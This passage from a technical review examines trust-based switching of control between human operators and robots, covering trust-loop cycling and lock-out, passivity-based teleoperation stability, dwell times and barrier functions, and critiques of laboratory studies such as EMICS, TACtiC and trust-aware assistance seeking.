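| Pessimistic | 1 minute | 4 minutes | −2.7 / −4.8 |
| Optimistic | 3 minutes | 24 seconds | 202 / 114 |

To show how such differences affect control, we change only the speeds in the earlier invented loop, with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. These speeds are illustrative, not the fitted values.

| Operator | Trust lost per step while the robot drives | Trust regained per step while the human drives | Robot drives for | Human drives for |
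|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | A fifth of the gap | A fifth of the gap | 6 steps | 4 steps |
| Quick to lose, slow to gain | Two-fifths | A tenth | 3 steps | 8 steps |
| Quick to gain, slow to lose | A tenth | Two-fifths | 12 or 13 steps | 2 steps |

Under the same rule and on the same road, the same car drives 60% of the time for the first passenger, 27% for the second and about 86% for the third. These differences don't reflect how well each passenger steers. The second passenger sees the least of the car's driving, so a lock-out is most likely to persist for that passenger.

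Williams and colleagues sorted people into groups by $A$ alone, and the ambivalent group looks balanced on that measure. But a dip in performance moves that group's trust almost three times as far as an equally large improvement does, because $B$ is 24.2 for dips and 8.9 for improvements. This group, which is the majority, is therefore also quicker to lose trust than to gain it, at least in response to performance.

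The pessimistic group is stranger, since its values of $B$ are negative. Taken literally, this means that these people's trust falls when the team finds survivors faster than usual and rises when it finds them more slowly. A robot using this model to win back trust would therefore try to do worse. More plausibly, performance had little effect on this group's trust and noise determined the sign. In either case, a designer should check the sign before using the model in a controller.

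The model itself contains a small lock-out at zero trust. Near the ends of the trust scale, Williams and colleagues replace the fitted coefficients with ones that push trust back towards the middle. But at exactly zero, all three terms of the equation are zero, so trust stays there however well the team performs. An implementation could avoid this by keeping trust above zero.

The fitting procedure also accepted only values of $A$ that would not make trust grow by itself, so the results can't be evidence that people's trust is stable. The robots did not respond to the trust estimates. Williams and colleagues leave that to future work, in which they hope the system will guide a supervisor's trust towards an appropriate level. It is therefore untested whether real ambivalent, pessimistic and optimistic supervisors would produce different cycles.

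### Keeping energy out of the handle

A different kind of instability can occur within seconds in *haptic teleoperation*. The operator commands a distant robot by moving a handle, and a motor in the handle lets the operator feel forces from the robot's side, such as resistance near an obstacle. In Saeidi and colleagues' scheme, trust scales both the commands and the force on the hand, and Wang identifies both scalings as possible sources of instability.

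Force times velocity is power, so integrating $F v$ over time gives the energy that has passed through the handle. The usual test is passivity, which requires $E_{\text{out}} \le E_{\text{in}}$, where $E_{\text{in}}$ includes any energy stored at the start.

Delay breaks this condition. Suppose the handle is meant to feel like a spring of stiffness $k$, but the force arrives $D$ seconds late. If the operator moves the handle back and forth a distance $X$ either side of the centre at angular frequency $\omega$, each cycle gives the hand

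$$E = \pi k X^2 \sin(\omega D)$$

more energy than the hand put in. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, 5 centimetres of movement, one cycle per second and a delay of a tenth of a second, the surplus is about 0.46 joules per cycle. That is nearly four times what the spring would hold at full stretch. On the way out, the late force is too weak and the operator does too little work. On the way back it is too strong. If friction and the operator's arm do not absorb the surplus, the handle shakes harder with every cycle.

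A changing gain can also add energy, even without any delay. If trust has halved the spring's stiffness, pushing the handle 5 centimetres takes 0.0625 joules. If the stiffness returns to its full value while the operator holds the handle there, the spring releases 0.125 joules when the handle moves back. A trust value that rises and falls in time with the operator's movements could therefore add energy on every cycle. Such timing is possible in principle because a shaking handle makes the operator's commands look erratic, and erratic commands may change the robot's rating of the operator.

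Passive parts connected through their forces and velocities form a passive system, so an engineer can make the handle, the communication channel and the robot passive separately. Wang's slides describe a method for each.

The handle moves only a few centimetres, but the robot can travel any distance, so designers usually let the handle's position set the robot's speed. A local control loop makes the handle passive with respect to a signal that combines its position and velocity.

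For the channel, the method is a *wave transformation*. Instead of sending velocity and force, each side sends a mixture of the two:

$$u = \frac{b v + F}{\sqrt{2b}}, \qquad w = \frac{b v - F}{\sqrt{2b}}, \qquad F v = \tfrac{1}{2}u^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$$

Here $u$ travels towards the robot, $w$ travels back, and $b$ is a constant that the designer chooses. The last equation shows that the power entering the channel is the power of the outgoing wave minus that of the returning wave. A fixed delay stores each wave's energy and releases it later, so the channel can't create energy.

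A varying delay needs more care because it can add energy. If the delay grows by 0.2 seconds every second, a wave sent over one second arrives over 1.25 seconds and delivers 25% more energy. Multiplying the wave by $\sqrt{1 - 0.2}$, or about 0.89, cancels the excess. A gain that changes with trust has a similar effect on the energy, so the designer has to limit the product of the two effects. Wang's analysis covers a channel in which the delay and the power scaling both vary.

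On the robot's side, the scheme uses a *passivity observer* and a *passivity controller*. The observer keeps a running total of the energy, $E_n = \sum F v\,\Delta t$. If the total goes negative, the robot's side has given out more than it received, and the controller adds just enough damping to absorb the difference:

$$F' = F + d\,v, \qquad d = \frac{-E_n}{v^2\,\Delta t} \quad \text{when } E_n < 0$$

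With updates every millisecond and a velocity of 0.1 metres per second, a deficit of 0.0001 joules requires a damping of 10 newton-seconds per metre, which adds a force of 1 newton. The method measures energy directly and needs no equations for the robot or its surroundings. For this reason, Shahzad used it in a University of Siegen dissertation to control a mobile robot over a delayed network, after trying a fuzzy controller based on sonar readings.

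Damping makes the operator feel the safety mechanism as well as the robot's surroundings. Saeidi and colleagues therefore give guidelines for adjusting how faithfully the system transmits force and velocity while staying passive. Atashzar (2016) addresses a related problem in rehabilitation robots with a controller that accounts for *excess of passivity*, the capacity of part of the system to absorb more energy than passivity requires. A controller that ignores this capacity may damp harmless forces.

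### What Saeidi's experiment measured

In a test with thirty people, participants performed 12.8% better and had 10.7% less workload with the trust-based scheme than with manual allocation, where they divided control themselves. They were also more satisfied with the trust-based scheme than with manual allocation or a version that allocated control optimally, and they trusted it 10.1% more than the optimal version.

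The gains in performance and workload are relative to manual allocation, where operators could do worse simply because they have to set the mix while steering. The force scaling also changed, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from trust. A version with a constant mix and the same force feedback would be a better test. The reported advantages over optimal allocation are in people's opinions of the system, which matter if the aim is to keep them using it.

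### Changing which robot leads

Switching creates another problem when one operator controls a group of robots. In *Trust-based leader selection for bilateral haptic teleoperation of multi-robot systems* (Saeidi, Mikulski and Wang, 2017), the robot with the highest trust score becomes the leader. The operator steers the leader and feels a force that depends on the leader's position relative to its neighbours. The robot-to-human trust score sets the strength of that force.

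The force on the operator's handle can jump when the leader changes, because the signal that determines the force changes too. For example, if the handle pushes back with 2 newtons for every metre between the leader and the middle of the group, replacing a leader 2 metres from the middle with one half a metre away cuts the force from 4 newtons to 1, although the operator has done nothing. The design smooths these jumps by passing the signal through a low-pass filter, and the proof uses a definition of passivity for systems whose inputs and outputs switch.

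If two robots have trust scores of 0.71 and 0.70, small changes in the scores could repeatedly switch which one leads. A designer could again add hysteresis by requiring a challenger's score to exceed the leader's by a margin, such as 0.1. Lock-out seems less likely here than in the gravel car because robots that are not leading still travel with the group, so the operator can see how they perform.

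Another way to limit switching is a *dwell time*, a minimum period between changes. Liao (2023), in *Trust-Based Variable Impedance Control and Passivity-Based Switched System Analysis*, works with a more flexible version, an average dwell time that depends on which mode the system is leaving and entering. The analysis gives each mode its own *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like number that shrinks while the system stays in that mode. A switch may increase the number. In the simplest case, if each switch multiplies it by at most $\mu$ and it then decays at rate $\lambda$, the system stays bounded when the average time between switches is longer than

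$$\frac{\ln \mu}{\lambda}$$

If a switch can double the number ($\mu = 2$) and the number decays at 0.1 per second, the required average time between switches is about 7 seconds. In the invented example, with three-second steps as in OPTIMo, the single threshold switches every 3.5 seconds on average and fails the test. The pair of thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6 switches every 15 seconds on average and passes. So hysteresis can make a machine's motion safe even though control still cycles.

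Liao applies this to a person and a robot arm moving an object together while the arm turns secondary tasks on and off. This gives a weak form of passivity and *practical stability*, which means the system stays within a bounded region but need not settle at a single point. For a similar reason, Williams and colleagues used a simple dwell time, a minimum wait between recorded changes to the formation's width, so that updates could not accumulate endlessly.

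### What the proofs leave out

A passive system can still have the worst loop in the first table, because the handle can satisfy the energy condition at every instant while control changes every step or two. The passivity argument holds for almost any trust signal whose scaling the design keeps within limits, even if the model of trust is wrong. For the same reason, it can't be used to predict how trust will change next or whether the operator will end up with a sensible share of the work.

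Energy-based proofs also usually assume that the person holding the handle is passive, meaning that their arm doesn't keep adding energy that builds up a vibration. An operator who grips hard and fights the handle may not satisfy that assumption, and trust is likely to be low at those moments.

Newer work tries to put a safety guarantee around changing authority. *Robust control barrier function-based shared control for cognitive-physical human-robot collaboration* (2026) starts from the complaint that existing methods handle either physical safety or the allocation of authority, but rarely both. It sets out to adapt authority to the operator's mental state while keeping formal guarantees when human input is uncertain. A *control barrier function* $h$ is positive in safe states, and the controller allows only commands that satisfy

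$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

For the gravel car, $h$ could be the distance to the ditch minus half a metre. With $\gamma = 0.5$ per second, the car may approach the ditch at no more than 0.75 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, and at no more than 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.7 metres away. The limit applies whether the human or the robot is steering, so a badly timed handover is less dangerous. It would not stop the cycle or a lock-out, since neither brings the car closer to the ditch.

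An engineer needs an equation for the person's trust to prove something about the cycle, and the conclusion can depend heavily on the equation's constants. In the invented example with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, trust approaches 0.3 while the robot drives, and control cycles. If trust approached 0.42 instead, the robot would never give up control. The 0.12 difference is about as large as OPTIMo's average error on the same scale. Williams and colleagues also found that people change from one session to the next.

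A designer can guard against some of these failures without modeling trust. The car could count its changes of control and, after more than a few in a minute, hold the current division and ask the passenger what they want. This would catch cycling whatever its cause, but it would miss lock-out, because a car that never gets the steering back produces no changes to count. To detect lock-out, the car would also need to track how long it has been since it last drove.

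## Laboratory tests of other triggers: workload, performance and robot self-confidence

Researchers built machines that change their own autonomy level long before anyone programmed one to estimate trust. These machines were originally meant to take over some of the work when the operator had too much to do, and hand it back when the workload fell. In work for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues studied how such shifts affect operators (*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, 1991). According to *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, the aim is to keep the operator's workload within a suitable range, because too little work can do as much harm as too much.

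*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists several possible triggers for changing the division of control, including critical events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiology, a model of the operator, and combinations of these. Under a critical-event rule, for example, an aircraft might switch on all its defences at the start of a particular attack manoeuvre. Such a rule is easy to build, but it doesn't depend on how the pilot is coping and does nothing in situations the designer didn't anticipate.

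### Giving a task back for ten minutes

An early experiment gave operators more work instead of less. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), participants did a tracking task and managed fuel in a flight simulation over three 30-minute sessions. Automation monitored the engines, and participants had to notice when the automation failed. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only participants whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard did so. In the control groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

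All groups were poor at noticing failures during the first 40 minutes. After ten minutes of manual control, both groups that had been given the task back noticed significantly more of them. These participants already had two other tasks, so a rule that only relieved busy operators would not have addressed the problem. A fixed schedule was enough to improve detection, without measuring the operator. In the gravel car, the equivalent would be to have the passenger steer one lap in every five, whatever their trust or workload. The experiment does not show why this works, since ten minutes of practice and a break in routine could each explain it.

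### Reading workload from the brain and heart

Performance is a weak signal when the operator has little to do. A group at NASA's Langley Research Center and Old Dominion University therefore used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their work, which includes Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, relied on an index of engagement:

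$$\text{engagement} = \frac{\text{beta}}{\text{alpha} + \text{theta}}$$

Fast beta waves tend to accompany alertness, and slower alpha and theta waves relaxation and drowsiness. If the strengths were 10 for beta, 12 for alpha and 8 for theta, the index would be 10 / (12 + 8) = 0.50. If beta then fell to 8 and alpha rose to 14, the index would drop to 8 / (14 + 8) = 0.36. To keep engagement steady, a system can give the operator a task to do by hand when the index drops and automate that task when the index rises.

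In one of the group's experiments, 48 students aged 18 to 40 did either one or three tasks from a set modelled on cockpit work, such as tracking, monitoring and communication. The system allocated tasks according to each student's own EEG and successfully regulated their engagement. It also affected their behaviour, reported workload and physiological signs of workload as the number of tasks rose. But the EEG index of engagement was both the trigger for allocating tasks and a measure of success, so regulating it does not show that the students worked better. In *Effects of a psychophysiological system for adaptive automation* (2003), Prinzel, Freeman and colleagues later examined tracking performance and workload, and also recorded the brain's responses to a secondary task.

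How well EEG detects difficult moments varies with the task. *Evaluation of an EEG-workload model in the Aegis simulation environment* describes a test of a five-level workload measure in a simulation of the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system. High readings accompanied nearly all the moments when operators had to identify an aircraft or respond to an alert, 77% of those when they selected a symbol on the display, and 70% of those when they answered a query. Over 95% of the high readings fell during difficult events, so false alarms were rare. But the researchers did this analysis afterwards, and a live system would have to detect high workload as events unfolded. The ship's computer also sends the alerts itself, so it could respond to some of these events without EEG.

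Heart rate is easier to record than EEG, but it also changes with stress and physical effort. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu counted people's errors when performance or heart rate triggered a change in task allocation, and when the system handed over a whole task or part of one.

### Helping someone who supervises several vehicles

The 2009 experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues tested the original idea of relieving an overloaded operator. Participants supervised a simulated drone aircraft and a ground robot on reconnaissance missions of about five minutes. They had six seconds to identify each target the aircraft found. The ground robot stopped seven times per mission, and each time participants had to send it onwards or reroute it. They also had to respond to their own call sign within five seconds and notice when a unit's icon moved on the map.

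People often miss such movements. In an earlier study by Durlach, which Parasuraman and colleagues cite, people noticed 79% of changes on a military map, but only 37% when something distracting happened on the screen, such as a window closing. Noticing map changes is therefore a rough measure of how much attention an operator has to spare.

A first experiment, with 16 people aged 18 to 26 and no automation, checked that the map task was sensitive enough and set the levels of difficulty. The main experiment compared missions with no automation, missions in which a program recognised the aircraft's targets throughout, and adaptive missions in which the same program switched on only when the operator's accuracy on the map task fell below a threshold. Both kinds of automation improved map accuracy and situation awareness and lowered workload. The adaptive kind raised map accuracy and lowered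 workload significantly more than the constant kind.

This is good evidence that timing matters, because the adaptive version never gave more help than the constant version. One possible reason is that constant automation led people to stop following the targets, as participants in the 1996 study had stopped following the engines. The result on map accuracy follows partly from the design, since the program switched on when map accuracy was low, but the result on workload does not. A designer who copied this method would also have to give the operator a map task, which would add to the workload being measured.

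Parasuraman and colleagues add that a system could respond to the operator's situation awareness as well as their workload, and cite Kaber and Endsley (2004), which they describe as work on air traffic management. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists Kaber and Endsley, along with Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000), among studies reporting that adaptive automation brought benefits such as better performance, lower workload, better awareness or maintained skills. However, each change of allocation interrupts somebody. Giele, Mioch and colleagues, in *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams*, therefore weigh the operator's mental load against the burden of switching to a new division of work.

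### Switching when the robot falls behind

The Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher (EMICS) ignores the operator's state and measures the robot's progress. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, designed it for a robot with two autonomy levels, teleoperation and autonomous navigation. A planning program acts as the expert. It works from an idealised map without obstacles or sensor noise, and continually calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The error $e_t$ is the difference between that speed and the robot's actual speed, and EMICS smooths it:

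$$E_t = 0.06\,e_t + 0.94\,E_{t-1}$$

The largest possible error is 0.1 metres per second, because the robot can't change speed by more than that at once. If the robot stops completely, the smoothed error passes 0.07 after 20 updates. If it keeps moving but is always 0.05 metres per second too slow, the smoothed error never reaches 0.07, so EMICS never responds to a driver who is only slightly slow.

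Chiou and colleagues derived both numbers, 0.06 and 0.07, by replaying recordings of people who had switched levels themselves and searching for the values that best reproduced the moments when they switched. A predicted switch more than five seconds away from any real one counted as a mistake. The final version uses fuzzy logic, which replaces the sharp threshold with overlapping categories of small, medium and large error. It changes the autonomy level when the error is large, unless the robot is reversing, which probably means it is getting out of trouble. EMICS can move control in either direction, and the operator can also switch at any time.

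Chiou and colleagues first tested it on a simulated robot. Sixteen people drove the robot through an arena and back. In some places, artificial noise in the laser scanner made autonomous navigation worse. In others, the operator had to judge whether pairs of drawn objects were the same shape, which took attention away from driving. The second test used a real robot in a university corridor and offices, with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in earlier experiments. They searched for hazard signs and for victims, which were represented by stuffed animals (a meerkat for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one). A box that wasn't on the map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces confused the laser, and the Wi-Fi was weak in one office.

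| Average per run | Operator drives throughout | Only the operator can switch | Both can switch | Only EMICS can switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot: time | not compared | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
| Simulated robot: workload score | not compared | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Simulated robot: switches | not compared | 10.4 | 13.6 (1.3 by EMICS) | 3.1 |
| Real robot: time | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s | not tested |
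| Real robot: workload score | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 | not tested |
| Real robot: switches | none | 9.1 | 15.1 (3.4 by EMICS) | not tested |

In the simulation, runs were about 11% faster when both could switch than when only the operator could, and operators reported a lower workload on the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire. They also finished the shape task sooner, in 34.5 seconds instead of 40. The task took them 34 seconds on its own, so driving the robot barely slowed them down. One participant said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful."

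The design of the comparison favours EMICS, however. The runs in which only the operator could switch came from an experiment seven months earlier, with the same people in the same arena, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. The noise and the shape task also never occurred together, so whenever the operator or the robot was struggling, the other was fit to take over. EMICS relies on this always being true, because it doesn't check whether the other would do better.

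Operators switched far more often than EMICS's criteria required. When only EMICS could switch, about three switches per run were enough to beat the operators' earlier times, and operators found this arrangement the least demanding. They drove fastest, though, when they could switch as well. Chiou and colleagues suggest that switching may have kept operators engaged, or that human and machine switching may complement each other.

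### Fighting over the controls

The results with the real robot were less favourable. Letting the operator switch saved about 38 seconds compared with driving by hand throughout, a significant difference. With EMICS added, the time fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. With only 12 people, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, but the researchers also had another explanation for the weaker result.

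Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or struggled to get through the narrowed doorway. EMICS detected that the robot was no longer making progress towards its goal and switched to autonomous navigation. The operator, who hadn't finished, switched back. Participants said they generally trusted EMICS, but some found it intrusive or felt it stopped them from driving freely. The more often EMICS switched, the longer the run took (r = 0.68). The conflicts may have slowed people down, or EMICS may have intervened more for people who were already slow.

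EMICS had a dwell time of a couple of seconds before it could switch control again, but this was too short because an operator may spend much longer inspecting a sign. A longer dwell time would reduce the conflict but would also leave a robot idle for longer when its operator was busy.

As in the muddy-field detour, the operator had changed the goal without telling the program. EMICS wrongly classified this as poor performance, just as OPTIMo would have classified it as distrust. Chiou and colleagues propose that a switcher should predict the operator's intention and give reasons for its switches. They also suggest an interface that lets the two sides negotiate, so that an operator in the middle of a manoeuvre could refuse to hand over control.

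### Asking the operators about trust

*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) then examined how operators felt about the same switcher. Twenty people drove a simulated robot to a victim and back five times. For ten of them, either the operator or EMICS could switch control, and for the other ten only the operator could. After each run they rated their trust in the robot, their confidence in themselves, and how well they and the robot understood each other, on a scale from 1 to 5.

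With EMICS, average trust in the robot rose from 4.6 on the first run to 4.9 on the last, self-confidence from 3.75 to 4.5, and shared understanding from 4.15 to 4.8. All three increases were significant. Ratings in the group without EMICS also rose, but not significantly. Trust averaged over all five runs did not differ significantly between the groups (4.71 with EMICS and 4.39 without). In the EMICS group, people who reported better understanding switched less often (ρ = −0.66) and finished sooner (ρ = −0.72).

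Trust was not significantly related to anything the EMICS group did, including how long they let the robot drive. The test is weak, because with ten people a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be significant, and most ratings were near the top of the scale. Still, the result does not support the idea that a switcher could have used these people's trust to decide who should drive.

The study also measured *locus of control*, how strongly people believe that their own actions, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens to them. Participants who believed this more strongly trusted the robot less when working without EMICS (ρ = −0.67), but there was no such link in the group with EMICS. Chiou et al. think a robot that can take the initiative may seem more like a colleague than a tool. No participant scored in the range for people who attribute events mainly to outside forces,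 so the study can't show how such people would respond. It also can't separate the effect of EMICS from chance differences between two groups of ten.

### Switching on the robot's own confidence

A robot may also notice that it is in trouble before it slows down. Roehr and Shi, in *Using a self-confidence measure for a system-initiated switch between autonomy modes*, describe a rule for a lunar rover and a smaller scout robot supervised from Earth. The robot estimates its chance of completing the current task from its past results, the state of its hardware and software, and the progress of the task. This robot self-confidence, $\kappa$, is a separate quantity from the operator's self-confidence. For navigation, it falls when the robot can't find a path or can't follow the one it has. The robot works alone as long as

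$$\kappa > 1 - \tau$$

Roehr and Shi call $\tau$ the operator's trust, but they calculate it from the robot's success rate, so in this report's terms it measures trustworthiness. For a new robot, $\tau$ starts at 0.5, and the observed success rate gradually replaces that value. If a robot needs 100 attempts for a full record and has succeeded in 90% of its first 40, $\tau$ is $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.66$, and the robot asks for help when its self-confidence falls to 0.34 or below.

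After 100 attempts at the same success rate, $\tau$ is 0.9 and the robot asks for help only when its self-confidence falls to 0.1. A robot with a good record would therefore carry on even when it estimated its chance of success at one in five. That may be acceptable for an instrument reading it can repeat, but a rover on the edge of a crater should give more weight to its present situation than to its record. The rule also fails when the robot is confidently wrong, for example when it follows a well-marked road to the wrong place.

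Roehr and Shi tested the rule only in simulation. Random events lowered the robot's self-confidence, and a simulated operator then helped for about a minute but failed in 10% of cases. The program raised the autonomy level only after 100 attempts with at least 80% success. The simulation illustrates how the rule behaves, but it can't show whether real operators would be ready when the robot requested help, because Roehr and Shi programmed both the operator and the robot's failures.

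### Switching on the operator's attention

*Multirobot Confidence and Behavior Modeling* (2021) describes a system that adjusts each robot in a team according to whether the operator is watching it. The same research group had earlier found that performance might fall when automation rose past some level, and that operator inattention might be part of the cause. The new system uses an eye tracker and the operator's mouse commands to calculate a value that the researchers call robot confidence, although it measures the operator's attention:

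$$c_k = \max(u_k,\; c_{k-1} - 1,\; 0)$$

Here $u_k$ is 240 if the operator is looking at the robot or giving it a command, and 0 otherwise. The system updates the value about 60 times a second, so without attention it falls from 240 to 0 in about four seconds. A brief glance restores it fully, so the system can't distinguish a glance from careful study.

Twelve people each did nine five-minute searches for hidden targets with four small robots. In some searches the robots sped up when their value was high, in others they slowed down when it was low, and in the rest their speed stayed constant. Changing the speed made no significant difference to performance (p ≥ 0.32 on all three measures). But in searches with a higher average value, participants found more targets (p < 0.01) and searched more efficiently (p < 0.05). Attention therefore seems to predict performance, though this could be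 because people paid more attention to the robots when the search was going well.

### From workload to trust

Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) had already brought trust and self-confidence into the study of adaptive automation through work on process control. The later experiments show why others found workload and performance insufficient as triggers. EMICS assumes that the operator is willing to hand over control and to take it back. This assumption was often false in the real-robot test, and neither the robot's speed nor the operator's workload measures willingness.

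Operators also have switching habits that don't depend on how well the robot is doing. In the simulated test, people who often switched autonomy levels when only they could do so also switched often when EMICS could too (r = 0.85), and the number of switches was unrelated to performance. Chiou and colleagues attribute some switching to personality and preference, and suggest that trust in the software may be one reason operators prefer a particular autonomy level.

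Distrust can also keep people from using automation at all. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, workers with brief training drove robots by remote control for many hours in protective suits, while radiation alarms went off. The robots had autonomous functions, but the operators drove them entirely by hand. Chiou and colleagues attribute this to a lack of trust. Those conditions would have set off a workload trigger for more autonomy, but the trigger would have been no use to an organisation that wouldn't let the robots drive themselves.

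An estimate of trust could help a robot predict whether its operator will accept a change of control, which an estimate of workload can't do. In their follow-up, Chiou and colleagues call for computational models of trust that could inform a switcher's decisions. They first want a better way to measure trust, because their questionnaire did not distinguish trust in the robot's driving from trust in its decisions about who should drive.

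The other signals are easier to check than trust. An experimenter can double the number of targets and see whether the EEG index changes, or compare a robot's speed with a planner's. The main reference for trust is the operator's own rating. In the EMICS group, the average rating rose by less than a tenth of the scale over five runs. OPTIMo's average error was larger than that, so a similar estimator could not reliably detect such a change.

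## Laboratory tests of autonomy set by inferred trust

Even a rough estimate of trust may be useful if the robot responds to it well. A *closed-loop* experiment tests this by having the same people work with a robot that adjusts its behaviour to its running estimate of their trust and with one that doesn't. However, this tests the estimate and the response together. If the robot slows down whenever its estimate of trust falls and the team does better, it may have slowed at the right moments, or slowing down may have helped regardless of timing.

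### Slowing down when trust falls

Xu tested TACtiC, the cautious mode that comes on when estimated trust drops, with 46 people from McGill's School of Computer Science, most of them graduate students in robotics. Participants supervised a simulated drone that followed highways, forest paths and coastlines. After a tutorial and five sessions to train a personal OPTIMo model, each person worked with three robots in random order. One robot never responded to trust, and the other two had the cautious mode, one in its mild setting and one in its strong setting. Xu told participants that only some of the robots would react to their trust, but not which ones.

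The comparison robot was a strong baseline. Like the other two robots, it learned from interventions as the gravel car did, and Xu had previously found such a robot more efficient than either an expert-tuned robot or manual steering.

Xu measured how much of the route the drone covered, how often the person steered by hand, how hard the robot seemed to be trying to collaborate, and how much the person trusted it. On average, both cautious robots covered more of the route and needed less manual steering, even though slowing down reduces the distance a drone can cover in a time-limited session. Most people also found them more collaborative. Participants trusted the mild version most and the strong version least. Many recognised the strong version's efforts but trusted it less because its slowness and delayed reactions frustrated them.

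None of these four measures differed significantly between the robots. Xu points out that the measures are totalled over whole sessions, while the cautious mode comes on only briefly. That is a plausible explanation, but it also means that the cautious mode made little difference over a whole session.

Xu then ranked the three robots for each person, once by coverage and manual steering combined and once by the two ratings combined. The mild version came first both times. The robots' ranks differed clearly on the ratings (p = 0.003) but only weakly on performance (p = 0.061). If there were no ties, the ratings result implies average ranks of about 1.6 for the mild version and 2.2 for each of the others, where 1 is best and chance would give 2. Rankings ignore the size of a difference, so a small preference shared by many people can be significant even when the average difference in scores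 is not. The evidence that people liked the mild version is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped them do the task.

It is also unclear how much the trust estimate contributed, because no robot in the study slowed down at any other time. Several participants praised the cautious robots for following the coastline smoothly without turning into every inlet. Xu credits the steering filter for this, and a filter that was always on over coastlines might have pleased them as much. A simpler trigger might also have worked, such as slowing down after each press of the "trust lost" button or after each intervention, without running OPTIMo.

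### Standing firm in a simulated rescue

Li and Zhang found larger effects in a study with fewer participants. Sixteen students played the earthquake rescue game with two robots under two conditions, in an order that varied between participants. In one condition, the robots inferred trust from the messages they received and adjusted their autonomy to match. In the other, each robot's autonomy stayed at a level based on the trust the participant had reported after practice.

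The teams avoided a gas explosion in almost every mission with the adaptive robots, significantly more often than with the fixed ones (p < 0.001). Participants also sent the adaptive robots fewer commands (p < 0.05). Mission time didn't differ significantly, but Li and Zhang timed only successful missions. Participants gave the adaptive robots higher ratings for ease, helpfulness, trust, teamwork and the effect of the robots' replies on trust (p < 0.001), and all 16 preferred them.

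The fixed robots were at a serious disadvantage because their autonomy stayed at the level set by participants' early trust, which Li and Zhang observed tended to be low. If a participant rated a robot 3 out of 10, its autonomy level became 0.3, and it would refuse both of two conflicting instructions sent on its way to the leak only 9% of the time, compared with 81% at a level of 0.9. Obeying led to explosions because only the robots could detect the gas.

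Both conditions used trust, one through an up-to-date estimate and the other through an out-of-date rating, so the study doesn't show that using trust is better than ignoring it. The simplest alternative would be to set every robot's autonomy at 0.9. People can respond well to fixed high autonomy. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024), participants tracked a path more accurately and trusted the robot more at a higher autonomy level, although they had less control and the robot did not estimate anything about them.

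The adaptive robots could also send trust-repair messages, such as one naming the building where they had observed a dangerous condition. People in the game can shut off a leak once they know about it, so such a message could prevent an explosion at any autonomy level. Participants might also give fewer commands because they would not need to ask what the robot was doing.

Messages can also change trust without any change in allocation. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, robots gave one of four kinds of message after a failed delivery. A model fitted to 16 people's choices estimated that high trust survived 88% of the time after a denial of fault, 83% after a short explanation, 74% after a long one and 67% after an apology with a promise. The study did not use these estimates to control the robots, but it shows that the opinions in Li and Zhang's experiment could have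 come partly from what the robots wrote. The results are also a reason to be cautious about using trust as a measure of success, because high trust survived most often when the robots blamed something else for the failure.

### Asking for help when trust is low

A robot can also use its estimate of a person's trust to decide when to ask for help. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava studied this in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), using a simulated robot arm that collected objects from grocery shelves. For each object, the robot either tried alone or asked its supervisor to collect it with a joystick. When it tried alone, the supervisor could let it continue or interrupt and take over manually. The robot succeeded with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones, which had an obstacle in the way. The team scored 3 points when the robot succeeded, 1 when it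 asked for help, 0 when the supervisor interrupted and −4 when the robot failed.

In a first experiment, the robot asked for help at random. Mangalindan and colleagues used data from 33 students to fit a model in which trust is either high or low. Supervisors with high trust let the robot try a hard object 94% of the time, and those with low trust 43% of the time. The fitted model describes changes in trust as follows:

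| Event | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success with a hard object | 100% | 64% |
| Failure or interruption with a hard object | 67% | 12% |
| Request for help with a hard object | 100% | 13% |
| Success with an easy object | 100% | 0% |
| Failure with an easy object | 29% | 0% |
| Request for help with an easy object | 100% | 0% |

The researchers then computed the best policy for a robot that can't observe trust directly. Under this policy, the robot always tries easy objects, and tries a hard one only if the probability that trust is high exceeds about 0.73. In the model, that probability starts at 0.82, so the robot tries the first hard object. If it fails, the probability drops to 0.57 and the robot asks for help with the next hard object. Each request raises the probability (to 0.63, 0.68, 0.72 and 0.75), so after four requests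 the robot tries a hard object again.

That recovery depends on the estimated 13% chance that a request restores trust. The estimate has a standard error of 17 percentage points, so the true value could easily be zero. In that case, the robot would never try a hard object again after an early failure. Because success with a hard object is the main way to regain trust in this model, the result would be the lock-out described earlier, this time caused by the robot's own choices.

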